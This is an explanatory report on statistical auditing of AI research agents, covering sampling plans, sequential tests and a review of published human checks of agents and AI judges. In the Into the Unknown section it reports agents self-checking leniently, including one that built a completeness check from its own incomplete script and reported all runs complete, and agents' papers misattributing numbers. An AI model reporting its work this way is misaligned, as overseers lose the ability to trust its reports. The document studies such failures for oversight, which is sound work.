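A laboratory that has estimated an agent's missed-error rate still has to decide whether to rely on the analyses that passed. Factories make this kind of decision by acceptance sampling, in which an inspector draws a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a permitted number of faulty items. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, published ready-made plans for products used in the Bell telephone system. They stress that the inspector uses the number of faults in the sample only to decide what to do next, not to estimate quality.

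### Choosing a plan

A plan has two numbers, the sample size n and the permitted number of errors c. If the true error rate is p, the chance of acceptance is the chance of finding c errors or fewer. For 59 cases with no errors allowed, this is (1 − p)^59. For 93 cases with one error allowed, it is

(1 − p)^93 + 93 × p × (1 − p)^92.

The operating curve of a plan gives this chance at every true error rate. The table shows a few points on three such curves.

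| True error rate | 59 cases, no errors allowed | 93 cases, one allowed | 153 cases, three allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 93% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

All three plans have a 95% chance of rejecting an agent with a 5% error rate, so they protect users equally well at that rate. But the smallest plan also has an almost even chance of rejecting an agent with a 1% error rate. Dodge and Romig call the chance of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk.

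A smaller sample can require more inspection overall. In Dodge and Romig's system, inspectors check every item in any batch that fails. In one of their examples, batches contain 1,000 items, of which 0.45% are normally defective. If inspectors sample 75 items and allow no defects, 71% of batches pass and inspectors examine an average of 340 items per batch. If they sample 170 items and allow two defects, 96% pass and the average falls to 205.

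If the agent's missed-error rate were 1%, the same arithmetic applied to the 1,800 passed analyses in the worked example gives an average of about 840 expert reviews under the 59-case plan and about 270 under the 153-case plan. Nobody will read all 1,800 analyses at three days each, so the auditor has to decide beforehand what will happen if the check fails. For example, an expert could have to read each passed analysis before anyone uses it, or the developers could have to repair the agent.

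### Why looking early breaks the guarantee

Expert reviews come in slowly, and somebody will want to stop as soon as the results look good. Suppose an auditor starts with the 59-case plan. Each time the agent fails, the auditor extends the sample, first to 93 cases with one error allowed, then to 124 with two, and finally to 153 with three. Each plan alone accepts an agent with a 5% error rate about 5% of the time. Used in sequence, they accept it 10.6% of the time, because the agent has four chances to pass.

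Testing accumulating data more often raises the chance of a false finding. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives figures for trials of two equally good treatments, in which researchers test for a difference at the 5% level as data accumulate. The chance of at least one false finding is 14% with five equally spaced looks, 19% with ten and 37% with 100.

An ordinary 95% interval has the same flaw, since its guarantee covers only a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor can still take a second sample if it is planned from the start. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes double sampling plans, in which a borderline first sample leads to a second one and the auditor chooses the limits for both before starting.

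### Wald's sequential test

Another remedy is the sequential test from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The auditor chooses an unacceptable error rate, here 5%, and a good one, here 1%, and keeps a running score that starts at 1.

1. If the next case is sound, multiply the score by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.042. A sound case is that much more likely from the good agent.
2. If the case is wrong, multiply the score by 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2.
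3. If the score reaches 20, accept the agent. If it falls to 0.1, reject it. Otherwise read another case.

This works because the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2, which is exactly 1 before rounding. A gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So an agent with a 5% error rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted, however often the auditor checks the score. The lower limit works the same way and keeps the chance of rejecting an agent with a 1% error rate below 10%.

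An agent with no errors passes after 73 cases, 14 more than under the fixed plan. Each error adds about 40 cases, so an agent with one error needs 113 cases to pass and an agent with two needs 153. An agent with two errors in its first 24 cases fails immediately.

The 1% agent passes about 94% of the time, about as often as under the fixed plan with 153 cases. But the sequential audit takes about 108 cases on average, which saves 135 working days. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same two risks needs fewer cases on average at either of the two named rates.

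The disadvantage is that nobody knows in advance how long the audit will take. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that Wald's test never became common in medical trials partly because it may not end when the true value lies between the two hypotheses. At an error rate of 2.5%, this audit takes about 130 cases on average, and some audits would take far more. An auditor who runs out of money can stop without accepting the agent, which doesn't increase the risk of accepting a bad one.

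### Confidence sequences

Wald's test gives a yes/no result about rates chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each case, and there is a 95% probability that every interval contains the true rate. The auditor can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

The auditor can build an upper bound by running a separate fair game for every candidate error rate p. Each game's score starts at 1. A sound case multiplies the score by 1 + 0.8p, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.2 + 0.8p. If p is the true rate, the average multiplier is 1, so the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor rules out every candidate whose score has reached 20, and the upper bound is the lowest rate ruled out.

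| Cases read so far | Ordinary 95% upper bound | Bound valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sound | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| 59 sound | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| 100 sound | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 99 sound, 1 wrong | 4.7% | 5.7% |

The number 0.8 is the stake. A fixed stake is simple, but with a 1% error rate the bound would stay near 2% however many cases were checked. Better versions set each new stake using only the results of earlier cases. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that an interval can shrink towards the true value, stay valid under any stopping rule, and still be less than twice as wide as an ordinary one. The extra width seems acceptable for an audit that somebody will look at every week anyway.

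### How election officials do it

In a risk-limiting audit, some election officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result. They stop once the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. Otherwise they keep checking, up to a full hand count if necessary. The stated risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops early when the reported winner lost.

Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain a version based on Wald's test. Suppose the reported winner has 60% of the vote. Officials start a score at 1, multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot for the winner, and multiply it by 0.82 for each valid vote for anyone else. If the score passes 9.9, they confirm the result at a 10% risk limit. If it falls below 0.011, they count all the ballots. If the first fourteen ballots were all for the winner, the audit would end there.

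An audit needs about 120 ballots on average if the winner really has 60% of the vote, and 3,860 if the winner has 52%. The size of the electorate hardly matters. Barack Obama won 61.1% of California's 13.7 million votes in 2008, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots could have confirmed his win. In *RiLACS*, Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) rebuilt these audits on confidence sequences, so that officials and observers can watch the interval narrow.

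An audit of an agent lacks two things that make election audits work: a full count that officials can always fall back on, and paper ballots that mostly have one correct reading. Lindeman and Stark warn that an election audit "might be mere theater" if officials can't show that the ballots are intact. An agent's data, code and logs need to be kept intact too, because an expert can't check an analysis that somebody has since altered.

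Lindeman and Stark also note that the risk limit is commonly misread as the chance that the final result is wrong. The same mistake is possible with agents. Suppose nine in ten of the agents submitted for audit are bad, with a 5% error rate, and the rest have a 1% error rate. Under the 59-case plan, a bad agent has only a 5% chance of passing, yet 44% of the agents that pass are bad.

### What ends the validity of a check

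Dodge and Romig wanted every item in a batch to come from "the same essential conditions". For an agent, those conditions include the model, the prompt, the tools and the field of research. If any of them changes, the old sample no longer represents the agent's current work.

Checking may need to be repeated when the agent changes, even if the self-review stays the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an AI judge's error rates depend on the work it reads, so an auditor generally can't carry them over from one agent to another. Suppose, as before, that the self-review catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and that 45% of the agent's 210 errors are obvious. If a new model stops making obvious errors, the total falls to about 115. An auditor who assumed the old overall catch rate of 57% would expect the self-review to miss about 50 of these. It would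 actually miss about 81, compared with 90 before, because the remaining errors are all subtle and it catches only 30% of those.

Audits can also be out of date before they finish. A 59-case audit would take one expert about eight months, and the best scores on the CRED benchmark rose sharply in five months. Several experts would have to work in parallel for the result to be of much use.

For a minor update, comparing the old and new versions may be enough. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) studies how to decide on updates with few human labels. An AI judge assesses both versions' answers to every prompt and helps choose which answers people should label, but the human labels correct the judge's mistakes.

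### Why repaired cases can't certify the repair

When experts find errors, developers will fix them and rerun the agent on the same cases. Suppose the 90 missed errors in the worked example have 30 causes, each responsible for three errors. Experts read 100 passed analyses and find five errors, each with a different cause. The developers fix all five causes completely, and the agent now gets all 100 cases right.

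A clean sample is evidence of quality only if a bad agent would probably not have produced one. The second result was certain to be clean because the developers had removed every error the experts found. Treating it as a fresh clean sample would give an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, but the true rate is 4.2% because the repair removed only 15 errors and left the other 75.

The guarantee in *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with few labels, holds only if developers freeze the model before anyone draws the evaluation cases. If developers later repair faults found in those cases, the cases are still useful for checking that the faults don't return, but the auditor needs a fresh random sample to certify the new version.

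Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a good response to a repair. After their agents fixed the faulty certificate checker, they withdrew the original claim and reran the whole benchmark. The new run certified 203 bounds, down from 269. The rerun took little effort because software did the checking, whereas expert reviewers would have to settle for checking a new sample.

If developers resubmit an agent with a 5% error rate after every failure, and their repairs achieve nothing, it has up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five audits. The auditor can keep the total risk of passing such an agent below 5%, however many audits follow, by allowing a 2.5% risk in the first audit and halving it in each later one. The first audit then needs 72 clean cases, the second 86 and the third 99.

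### Small samples on a continuing schedule

Between major audits, experts could read ten passed analyses every month. A month in which they find no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below 26%. Twelve such months give a pooled sample of 120 analyses, which lowers that upper bound to 2.5%.

Pooling assumes that nothing relevant changed during the year. If the error rate did vary, the bound still holds for the average of the monthly rates, but not for the latest month. An agent whose error rate rose to 15% in December would still have a 20% chance of a clean sample that month. The auditor should start a new pool after every known change, and record model versions so that changes don't go unnoticed.

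Small samples are slow to reveal changes that nobody announced. Suppose the auditor raises an alarm whenever a month's ten cases contain two or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about 5%. If the rate jumps to 10%, the alarm takes an average of almost four months to go off.

Cases can be sampled for expert review as they arrive instead of monthly. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), AI judges assess every case, and the system decides at random whether to send it to a person, within a long-run budget. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* quotes a 1942 passage in which Dodge recommends more inspection for important characteristics and less for producers with a good record. For agents, a good record should reduce checking only until the next change.

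### Setting the tolerated error rate

The 5% limit in these examples is arbitrary. A better limit would depend on how much harm a missed error does and how much work it takes to look for one.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out for people checking AI drafts. Suppose finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. If there is a chance q that the draft contains an error, one more minute of checking finds it with probability of about q/κ and saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore stops being worthwhile when q falls below

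κ / (c − R).

If it takes 5 minutes to check a draft, 10 minutes to repair an error and 10 hours to undo the damage from an error that gets through, checking every draft saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is no higher than that, people would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

Scientific review is closer to all or nothing, since an expert needs about three days (24 hours) to judge an analysis at all. Reading one more passed analysis is then worthwhile if

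missed-error rate × share of errors the expert finds × cost of a missed error > cost of the review.

If a missed error wastes 480 hours of other people's work and experts find every error, the break-even rate is 24 / 480, or 5%. If the error wastes 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work, the rate is 1.2%. Certifying that the error rate is below 1.2% takes 249 reviews that find no errors, or almost 750 working days.

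Such an audit makes sense only if people will rely on many analyses from the same version of the agent. If the agent produces only 200 before its next update, then to rule out three or more errors, experts would have to read 126 of them and find none. For a similar reason, Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, objects to fixing the two risks without regard to batch size.

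When the error rate is uncertain, comparing its upper bound with the limit is safer than comparing the best estimate. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks a fairly unreliable model is ten times better than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, compared with about 7 minutes for someone who thinks it is ten times worse. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on briefs containing nine figures. When told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

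## What have published checks of scientific agents established?

Few published checks test how well an agent judges its own analyses. Most test either the agent's work or a separate AI judge that scores benchmark results, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the other.

The 95% intervals here are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts, unless a study supplied its own. The Wilson intervals assume that cases were drawn independently and at random, an assumption that several of the samples do not fully meet.

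### Kosmos: four in five statements held up

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that takes a dataset and a research objective, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites code or a paper. They extracted 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Expert scientists, who could not see the code or papers the agent had cited, classified each statement as supported or refuted using their own analyses or literature searches. The check did not include any self-review by the agent.

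| Type of statement | Supported | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) | 71% to 86% |

(The paper gives percentages, and these counts fit them.) The interpretations did worst, and they are the statements that turn results into conclusions.

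The experts could at first answer "unsure". Mitchener and colleagues reviewed those answers, and where a statement was malformed or lacked information, they clarified it and asked the expert for a definite verdict. This produces a complete set of verdicts, but the expert is then judging an improved version of what Kosmos wrote. Each statement counts for about one percentage point, so changing ten from "unsure" to "supported" this way would raise the result by about ten points. An auditor who does this should publish the verdict counts from before and after the clarifications.

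All 102 statements came from three reports. Even a correlation of 0.05 between statements in the same report would give a design effect of about 2.7. The sample would then be equivalent to about 38 independent statements, and the overall interval would widen to between 64% and 89%. No formula can correct for the choice of reports, because they were picked rather than randomly sampled.

About four in five statements in these three reports held up, but the check is weaker evidence about Kosmos reports in general. A typical Kosmos "discovery narrative" contains 25 claims, so at this rate about five would be wrong, and the reader wouldn't know which. Kosmos also dates from November 2025, and newer agents may well do better.

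### AutoAnalysis: a human check with no published result

In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents carried out a whole meta-analysis of studies in which people work with AI. The agents screened 15,495 records by title and abstract and kept 2,403. They then read the full papers, kept 420, and extracted 1,955 effect sizes.

After the pipeline was final, the three authors checked 30 papers at each of the three steps. They report no agreement rate or error count, so a confidence interval can't be calculated. They accurately call the exercise a "sanity check rather than a formal reliability study".

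Published figures cover an audit by another agent, which ran on a different developer's model and re-examined 30 randomly chosen papers at each step. The audit is a form of self-review because the auditor belongs to the same pipeline as the agent it checked.

| Step | Audit agent agreed | 95% interval | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 90% | 74% to 97% | 84% |
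| Full-text review | 83% | 66% to 93% | 83% |

These figures are hard to interpret because the pipeline rejected most papers at both steps (last column), so an auditor that rejected every paper without reading it would have scored about as well. Vaccaro and colleagues explain that all the full-text disagreements involved papers the auditor could not obtain. That makes the disagreements less worrying, but it leaves even fewer papers that the auditor actually checked.

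At the extraction step, the auditor found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. If the auditor never missed an error, at most 9.5% of papers would contain such an error. No human check establishes how many errors the auditor misses.

Eligible papers that the agents rejected are the bigger worry. A random sample of 30 screening decisions contains about 25 rejections. Even if all 25 were correct, up to 11% of the 13,092 rejected records, or nearly 1,500, could be mistakes. The meta-analysis includes 420 papers. To bound this risk, an auditor would have to sample the rejections separately and read many more of them.

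### Brain Researcher: 96% agreement with a verdict already on the page

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a system that helps AI agents analyse brain scans. One of the paper's benchmarks tests whether the sources agents cite support the agents' claims. Three AI judges read each source, and a claim earns credit only if the source fully supports it.

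To validate the automated scoring, the team drew a random sample of 272 scored results, 20% of the total across its benchmarks, and published the seed. They checked each result by hand "against the recorded automated verdict" and confirmed 261, or 96% (interval 93% to 98%). The sampling is the best of any check described so far, but the reviewers were not blinded. They were also checking AI judges separate from Brain Researcher, so the 96% doesn't measure Brain Researcher's work or its self-review.

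All 11 disagreements concerned citations. In nine of them, the judge had called a source unrelated and the human thought it gave partial support. Correcting those nine labels would not change any scores, because neither label earns credit. The human and the judges agreed on whether to give credit for 271 of 272 items, and the one correction that would change a score, from full support to partial, would lower it. The audit therefore gives no reason to think the score is too low, although Chen and colleagues infer that the judges were strict and that the benchmark understates how well Brain Researcher does.

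The AI judges did not all agree with each other this well. Two of the three agreed on 96% of the citations from agents that used Brain Researcher. The third gave credit more readily and agreed with one of the other two only 80% of the time. No reviewer could agree with both of those two judges on 96% of the same items, because the judges would then have to agree with each other on at least 92%. The audit's 96% therefore depends on which judge's verdicts the reviewers saw. It shows that people who saw a judge's label seldom changed it.

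The Brain Researcher paper reports one serious error that the system's self-review, a separate component, did not flag. A collaborator wanted to know whether people with schizophrenia differ from healthy people more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over the scoring. It counted any statistically significant difference as support, even when the difference was in the wrong direction, so almost every comparison appeared to support the hypothesis. A person found the mistake by reading the code and looking at the plots. After correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis.

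The team then added a check on the direction of effects and tested the self-review on 60 short written cases. It passed none of the 16 invalid cases, which gives an exact upper bound of 17% on its pass rate for invalid cases. It blocked none of the five valid cases, which is compatible with a true blocking rate of up to 45%. The team assembled the cases after finding the sign error, and the cases have the same origins as the rules that the self-review applies. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a test of internal consistency, not as an error rate for real analyses.

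### XCIENTIST: 14 of 20 labels survived

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a research system that keeps records linking each claim to its sources, code and experiments. An automated audit labelled 706 such links from XCIENTIST and three other systems as supported, drifted (the claim doesn't match its evidence) or unverifiable. Human reviewers then examined 20 selected records, so this is another check of a separate AI judge.

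| Automated label | Records reviewed | Label kept by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 5 | 5 |
| Drifted | 5 | 4 |
| Unverifiable | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 14 (70%) |

The human reviewers agreed with 14 of the 20 labels, which gives a confidence interval of 48% to 86%. That interval would apply to the whole audit only if the 20 records were a random sample of it, and their mix of labels is clearly different. In the main audit, about 70% of the records were labeled supported, 2% drifted and 28% unverifiable. If the reviewers had agreed with each label as often across the whole audit as they did in the sample, overall agreement would be about 85%. That estimate rests on five or ten hand-picked records per label, so it mainly shows how much the selection could matter.

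The six changed labels are more informative than the percentage. Five went from unverifiable to supported because the reviewers could look for evidence outside the bundle that the automated audit had used. In one case, they recovered the records of two runs and confirmed that each result came from the intended code. The sixth label changed because the reviewers and the audit differed on what a sentence attributed to the literature. No label changed from supported to wrong, but the review included only five claims that the audit had labeled supported, so up to 45% of such labels could still be wrong.

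This affects how to read the paper's headline measure, which adds drifted and unverifiable claims together. XCIENTIST scores between 3.6% and 16.7%, lower than the other systems in all nine comparisons. Wang and colleagues say that most of this advantage comes from having fewer unverifiable claims, so it mostly reflects better records, which help an auditor but don't make the claims true.

"Drifted" also covers mistakes of very different sizes, each counted as one claim. One claim said that a training technique had helped on one task and hurt on two others, when the opposite was true. Another gave a range of improvements as 1.06–1.75% instead of 1.05–1.76%.

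### Into the Unknown: who checked the judge behind 114 failures?

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine AI agents attempted each follow-up. A judge running on GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 resulting papers four times and combined the grades by majority vote. It failed 114 papers (84%) on integrity, most often because the paper didn't match the code or its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.

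To validate the judge, Lee and colleagues gave the original authors three anonymised AI-written papers each, in random order. They split the authors' comments into separate criticisms and checked whether the grading rubric covered each one and whether the judge agreed with it.

| Question to the expert | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the follow-up's goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 (100%) |
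| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 (83%) |
| Is it near the standard of your own paper? | 73 | 55 | 35 (64%) |

The perfect score in the top row (interval 91% to 100%) is good evidence that the judge detects the shortcomings scientists see when a paper misses its goal. But none of the three questions is about integrity, and a scientist who reads only the paper can't tell whether its numbers match the logs. So the 41 matches don't validate the 114 integrity failures.

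The test also mostly measures whether the judge shares experts' criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper on every point would have scored very well. Each of the 135 papers did fail the rubric for its research goal. Estimating the judge's false-alarm rate would require testing it on work that experts consider sound.

Repeating the judgment gives some idea of its stability. In four runs on each of 52 papers, the GPT-6 Astra judge reached the same integrity decision every time for 86.5% of the papers, and a judge running on Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%.

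In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked directly at the integrity failures. They regraded 30 of the papers with a different model and agent software, keeping the same prompt and rubric. The new judge ranked the developers' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking may therefore be fairly robust, but the figure of 114 depends on the judge.

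In a hand-labelled set of 256 numerical claims from 18 papers, about four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support did exist in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Many of the integrity failures therefore involve misattributed numbers, and fewer involve invented ones. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

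Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also checks the context of each number, and they tested it against annotators who could not see its verdicts. Of the 85 claims the program certified, 78 were traceable to the right source (92%, with an interval from 84% to 97%). Between 57% and 72% of the claims it did not certify were also traceable. Checking both groups showed that a pass is strong evidence that a claim is traceable, but a failure is only weak evidence that it isn't.

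In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues read a random sample of 64 of the agents' working records and found lenient self-checking in 58 (91%, interval 81% to 96%). In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the script that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from the list in that script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on this result in later reviews. A human would have spotted the gap by comparing the results with the original plan, but not by comparing them with the agent's own checklist.

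### Neurodata Without Boredom: rating every decision

The checks above sampled a few cases or a few kinds of criticism. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) used a slower method and checked every decision their agents made. They gave two coding agents the data, code and text of eight neuroscience papers and asked them to convert the data into a common format. Each agent did each paper three times, for a total of 48 runs. The researchers wrote their own solution for every paper, broke the task into separate decisions, and had two people independently rate all 1,236 of the agents' decisions.

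The first evaluator found mistakes in 159 decisions (12.9%). A run includes about 26 decisions, and one bad choice can spoil a dataset. Only 11 of the 48 runs passed every automatic check on the finished data, and even those checks could be misleading. In one run, the agent averaged the brain recordings over such long intervals that much of the signal disappeared, yet the result scored better than the human solution.

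AI judges then rated the same decisions, either with or without the human reference solution. The judges were separate agents from the same two model families, so their ratings resemble a self-review by a fresh copy of the agent. The table uses the first evaluator's ratings as the ground truth.

| Reviewer | Mistakes caught (of 159) | False alarms (of 1,077) | Missed-error rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
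| Second human | 95 (60%) | 59 (5%) | 5.9% | 90% |
| Claude, no reference | 45 (28%) | 87 (8%) | 10.3% | 84% |
| Codex, no reference | 89 (56%) | 234 (22%) | 7.7% | 75% |
| Claude, with reference | 114 (72%) | 219 (20%) | 5.0% | 79% |
| Codex, with reference | 137 (86%) | 332 (31%) | 2.9% | 71% |
| Passing everything | 0 | 0 | 12.9% | 87% |

Every AI judge agreed with the human less often than a judge that approved everything would have. Giving the judges a reference solution made them much better at finding mistakes, but it lowered their agreement rates because they also raised many more false alarms. The judge with the highest agreement rate missed 72% of the mistakes.

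Without a reference solution, as is normal in research, a pass from the Claude judge lowered the risk of a mistake only from 12.9% to 10.3%. The intervals for the catch rates, 22% to 36% for Claude and 48% to 64% for Codex, are somewhat too narrow because the decisions come from only eight datasets. Having one company's model judge the other's work brought no clear improvement.

The human ratings have limits too. The two evaluators agreed on 90% of decisions, but their kappa was about 0.55, and the second flagged only 60% of the decisions the first had flagged. A study with one evaluator would have found a similar error rate but a rather different list of errors.

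These figures come from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Zhang and Branson later tested newer models as agents and used the reference-aided judges to score them. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with an improved prompt, averaged 91% but didn't eliminate failures over a whole run.

### The Erdős problems: grading everything the verifier passed

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closest to measuring the missed-error rate of a self-review. Feng and colleagues ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. The agent's own verifier checked proofs written in ordinary language, and mathematicians then graded everything that passed.

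| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers passed by the verifier | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could grade | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 (68.5%) |
| Technically correct | 63 (31.5%) |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 (6.5%) |

The missed-error rate was 68.5%. This figure has no sampling error for this batch because the mathematicians reviewed every answer. They could not grade 12 of the answers, so the rate could be between 65% and 70%. For estimating the rate on similar problems, the interval would be 62% to 75%.

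The last two rows show how much the missed-error rate depends on the definition of "wrong". Fifty answers were technically correct but relied on a reading of the problem that made it trivial or missed the point. If those count as wrong, the rate rises to 93.5%.

The verifier may still have been useful despite such a high rate. It caught at most about 78% of the errors, a figure that assumes every answer it held back was wrong, because the mathematicians didn't grade those answers. Most of the agent's attempts at open problems were bound to fail, and when right answers are that scarce, even a fairly good filter lets through more wrong answers than right ones. The 68.5% applies to one agent on one set of problems at the start of 2026, and newer systems are much stronger at mathematics.

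Experts could have discovered the problem by grading 20 randomly chosen answers, of which they would have found about 14 flawed. Grading every answer was still worthwhile because it identified the 13 worth keeping.

### The checks side by side

The table adds four checks from earlier sections: AutoMat, the study of forking paths, NumTrace and DMAIC-Bench.

| Check | What it tested | Cases | Who judged | Saw the verdict? | Result (95% interval) |
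|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchener and colleagues (Kosmos) | Agent's work | 102 statements from 3 chosen reports | Expert scientists | No verdict to see | 79% accurate (71–86%) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, human check | Agents' work | 30 papers per step | The authors | Not stated | None published |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, agent audit | Agents' work | 30 random papers per step | Another AI model | Not stated | 90% (74–97%) and 83% (66–93%) agreement |
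| Chen and colleagues (Brain Researcher) | Separate AI judges | 272, a random 20% | The team | Yes | 96% agreement (93–98%) |
| Wang and colleagues (XCIENTIST) | Separate AI judge | 20 selected records | Human reviewers | Unclear | 70% of labels kept (48–86%) |
| Lee and colleagues (Into the Unknown) | Separate AI judge | 41 criticisms of goals missed | Authors of the original papers | Apparently not | 100% agreement (91–100%) |
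| Zhang and Branson | Agents' work and separate AI judges | All 1,236 decisions in 48 runs | Two human evaluators | No | 13% of decisions wrong; judges without a reference caught 28% (22–36%) and 56% (48–64%) |
| Erdős problems | Self-review | All 212 passed answers | Mathematicians | Yes, all had passed | 68.5% of passed answers flawed (62–75%) |
| AutoMat | Separate AI judge | 40 runs | Authors of the original studies | No | 95% agreement on success (83–99%) |
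| Forking paths | Separate AI judge | 40 random analyses | Three statistically trained reviewers | Apparently not | 70% agreement (55–82%) |
| NumTrace | Checking program | 420 items, stratified | One financial analyst | Saw two AI models' labels | 88% of claims passed one check (83–92%) |
| DMAIC-Bench | Agents' work | 40 decisions, stratified | Expert panel | No | 47% relied on invalid evidence (31–61%) |

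Only the Erdős study had people grade a full set of real answers that a system's own reviewer had passed, and it did not include the answers the reviewer held back. None of these checks gives both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for an agent's self-review of real scientific work, so readers have to estimate how far to trust a pass from such a review by extrapolating from judges that were doing other tasks.

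Agreement is high mostly in checks whose design made it easy to reach. The Brain Researcher team could see the verdicts it was confirming, and the 41 matches in *Into the Unknown* started from experts' criticisms. AutoMat is an exception, since its experts were blinded and still nearly always agreed with the judge on success or failure.

The two fullest reviews had the least favorable results, partly because open mathematical problems and unfamiliar datasets are hard. But these reviews also confirmed 159 and 137 errors, enough to show what the AI reviewers had missed. The XCIENTIST review included only four claims that the humans considered drifted, too few for a meaningful catch rate.

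Several teams also checked their own systems or benchmarks, so the people deciding the borderline cases often had a stake in the answer. That isn't a reason to dismiss the results, and Brain Researcher and AutoAnalysis are open about the limits of their checks. Publishing the individual verdicts helps, because outsiders can then reach a different conclusion from the same data. Brain Researcher's 11 disagreements could be recalculated only because the paper listed every one.
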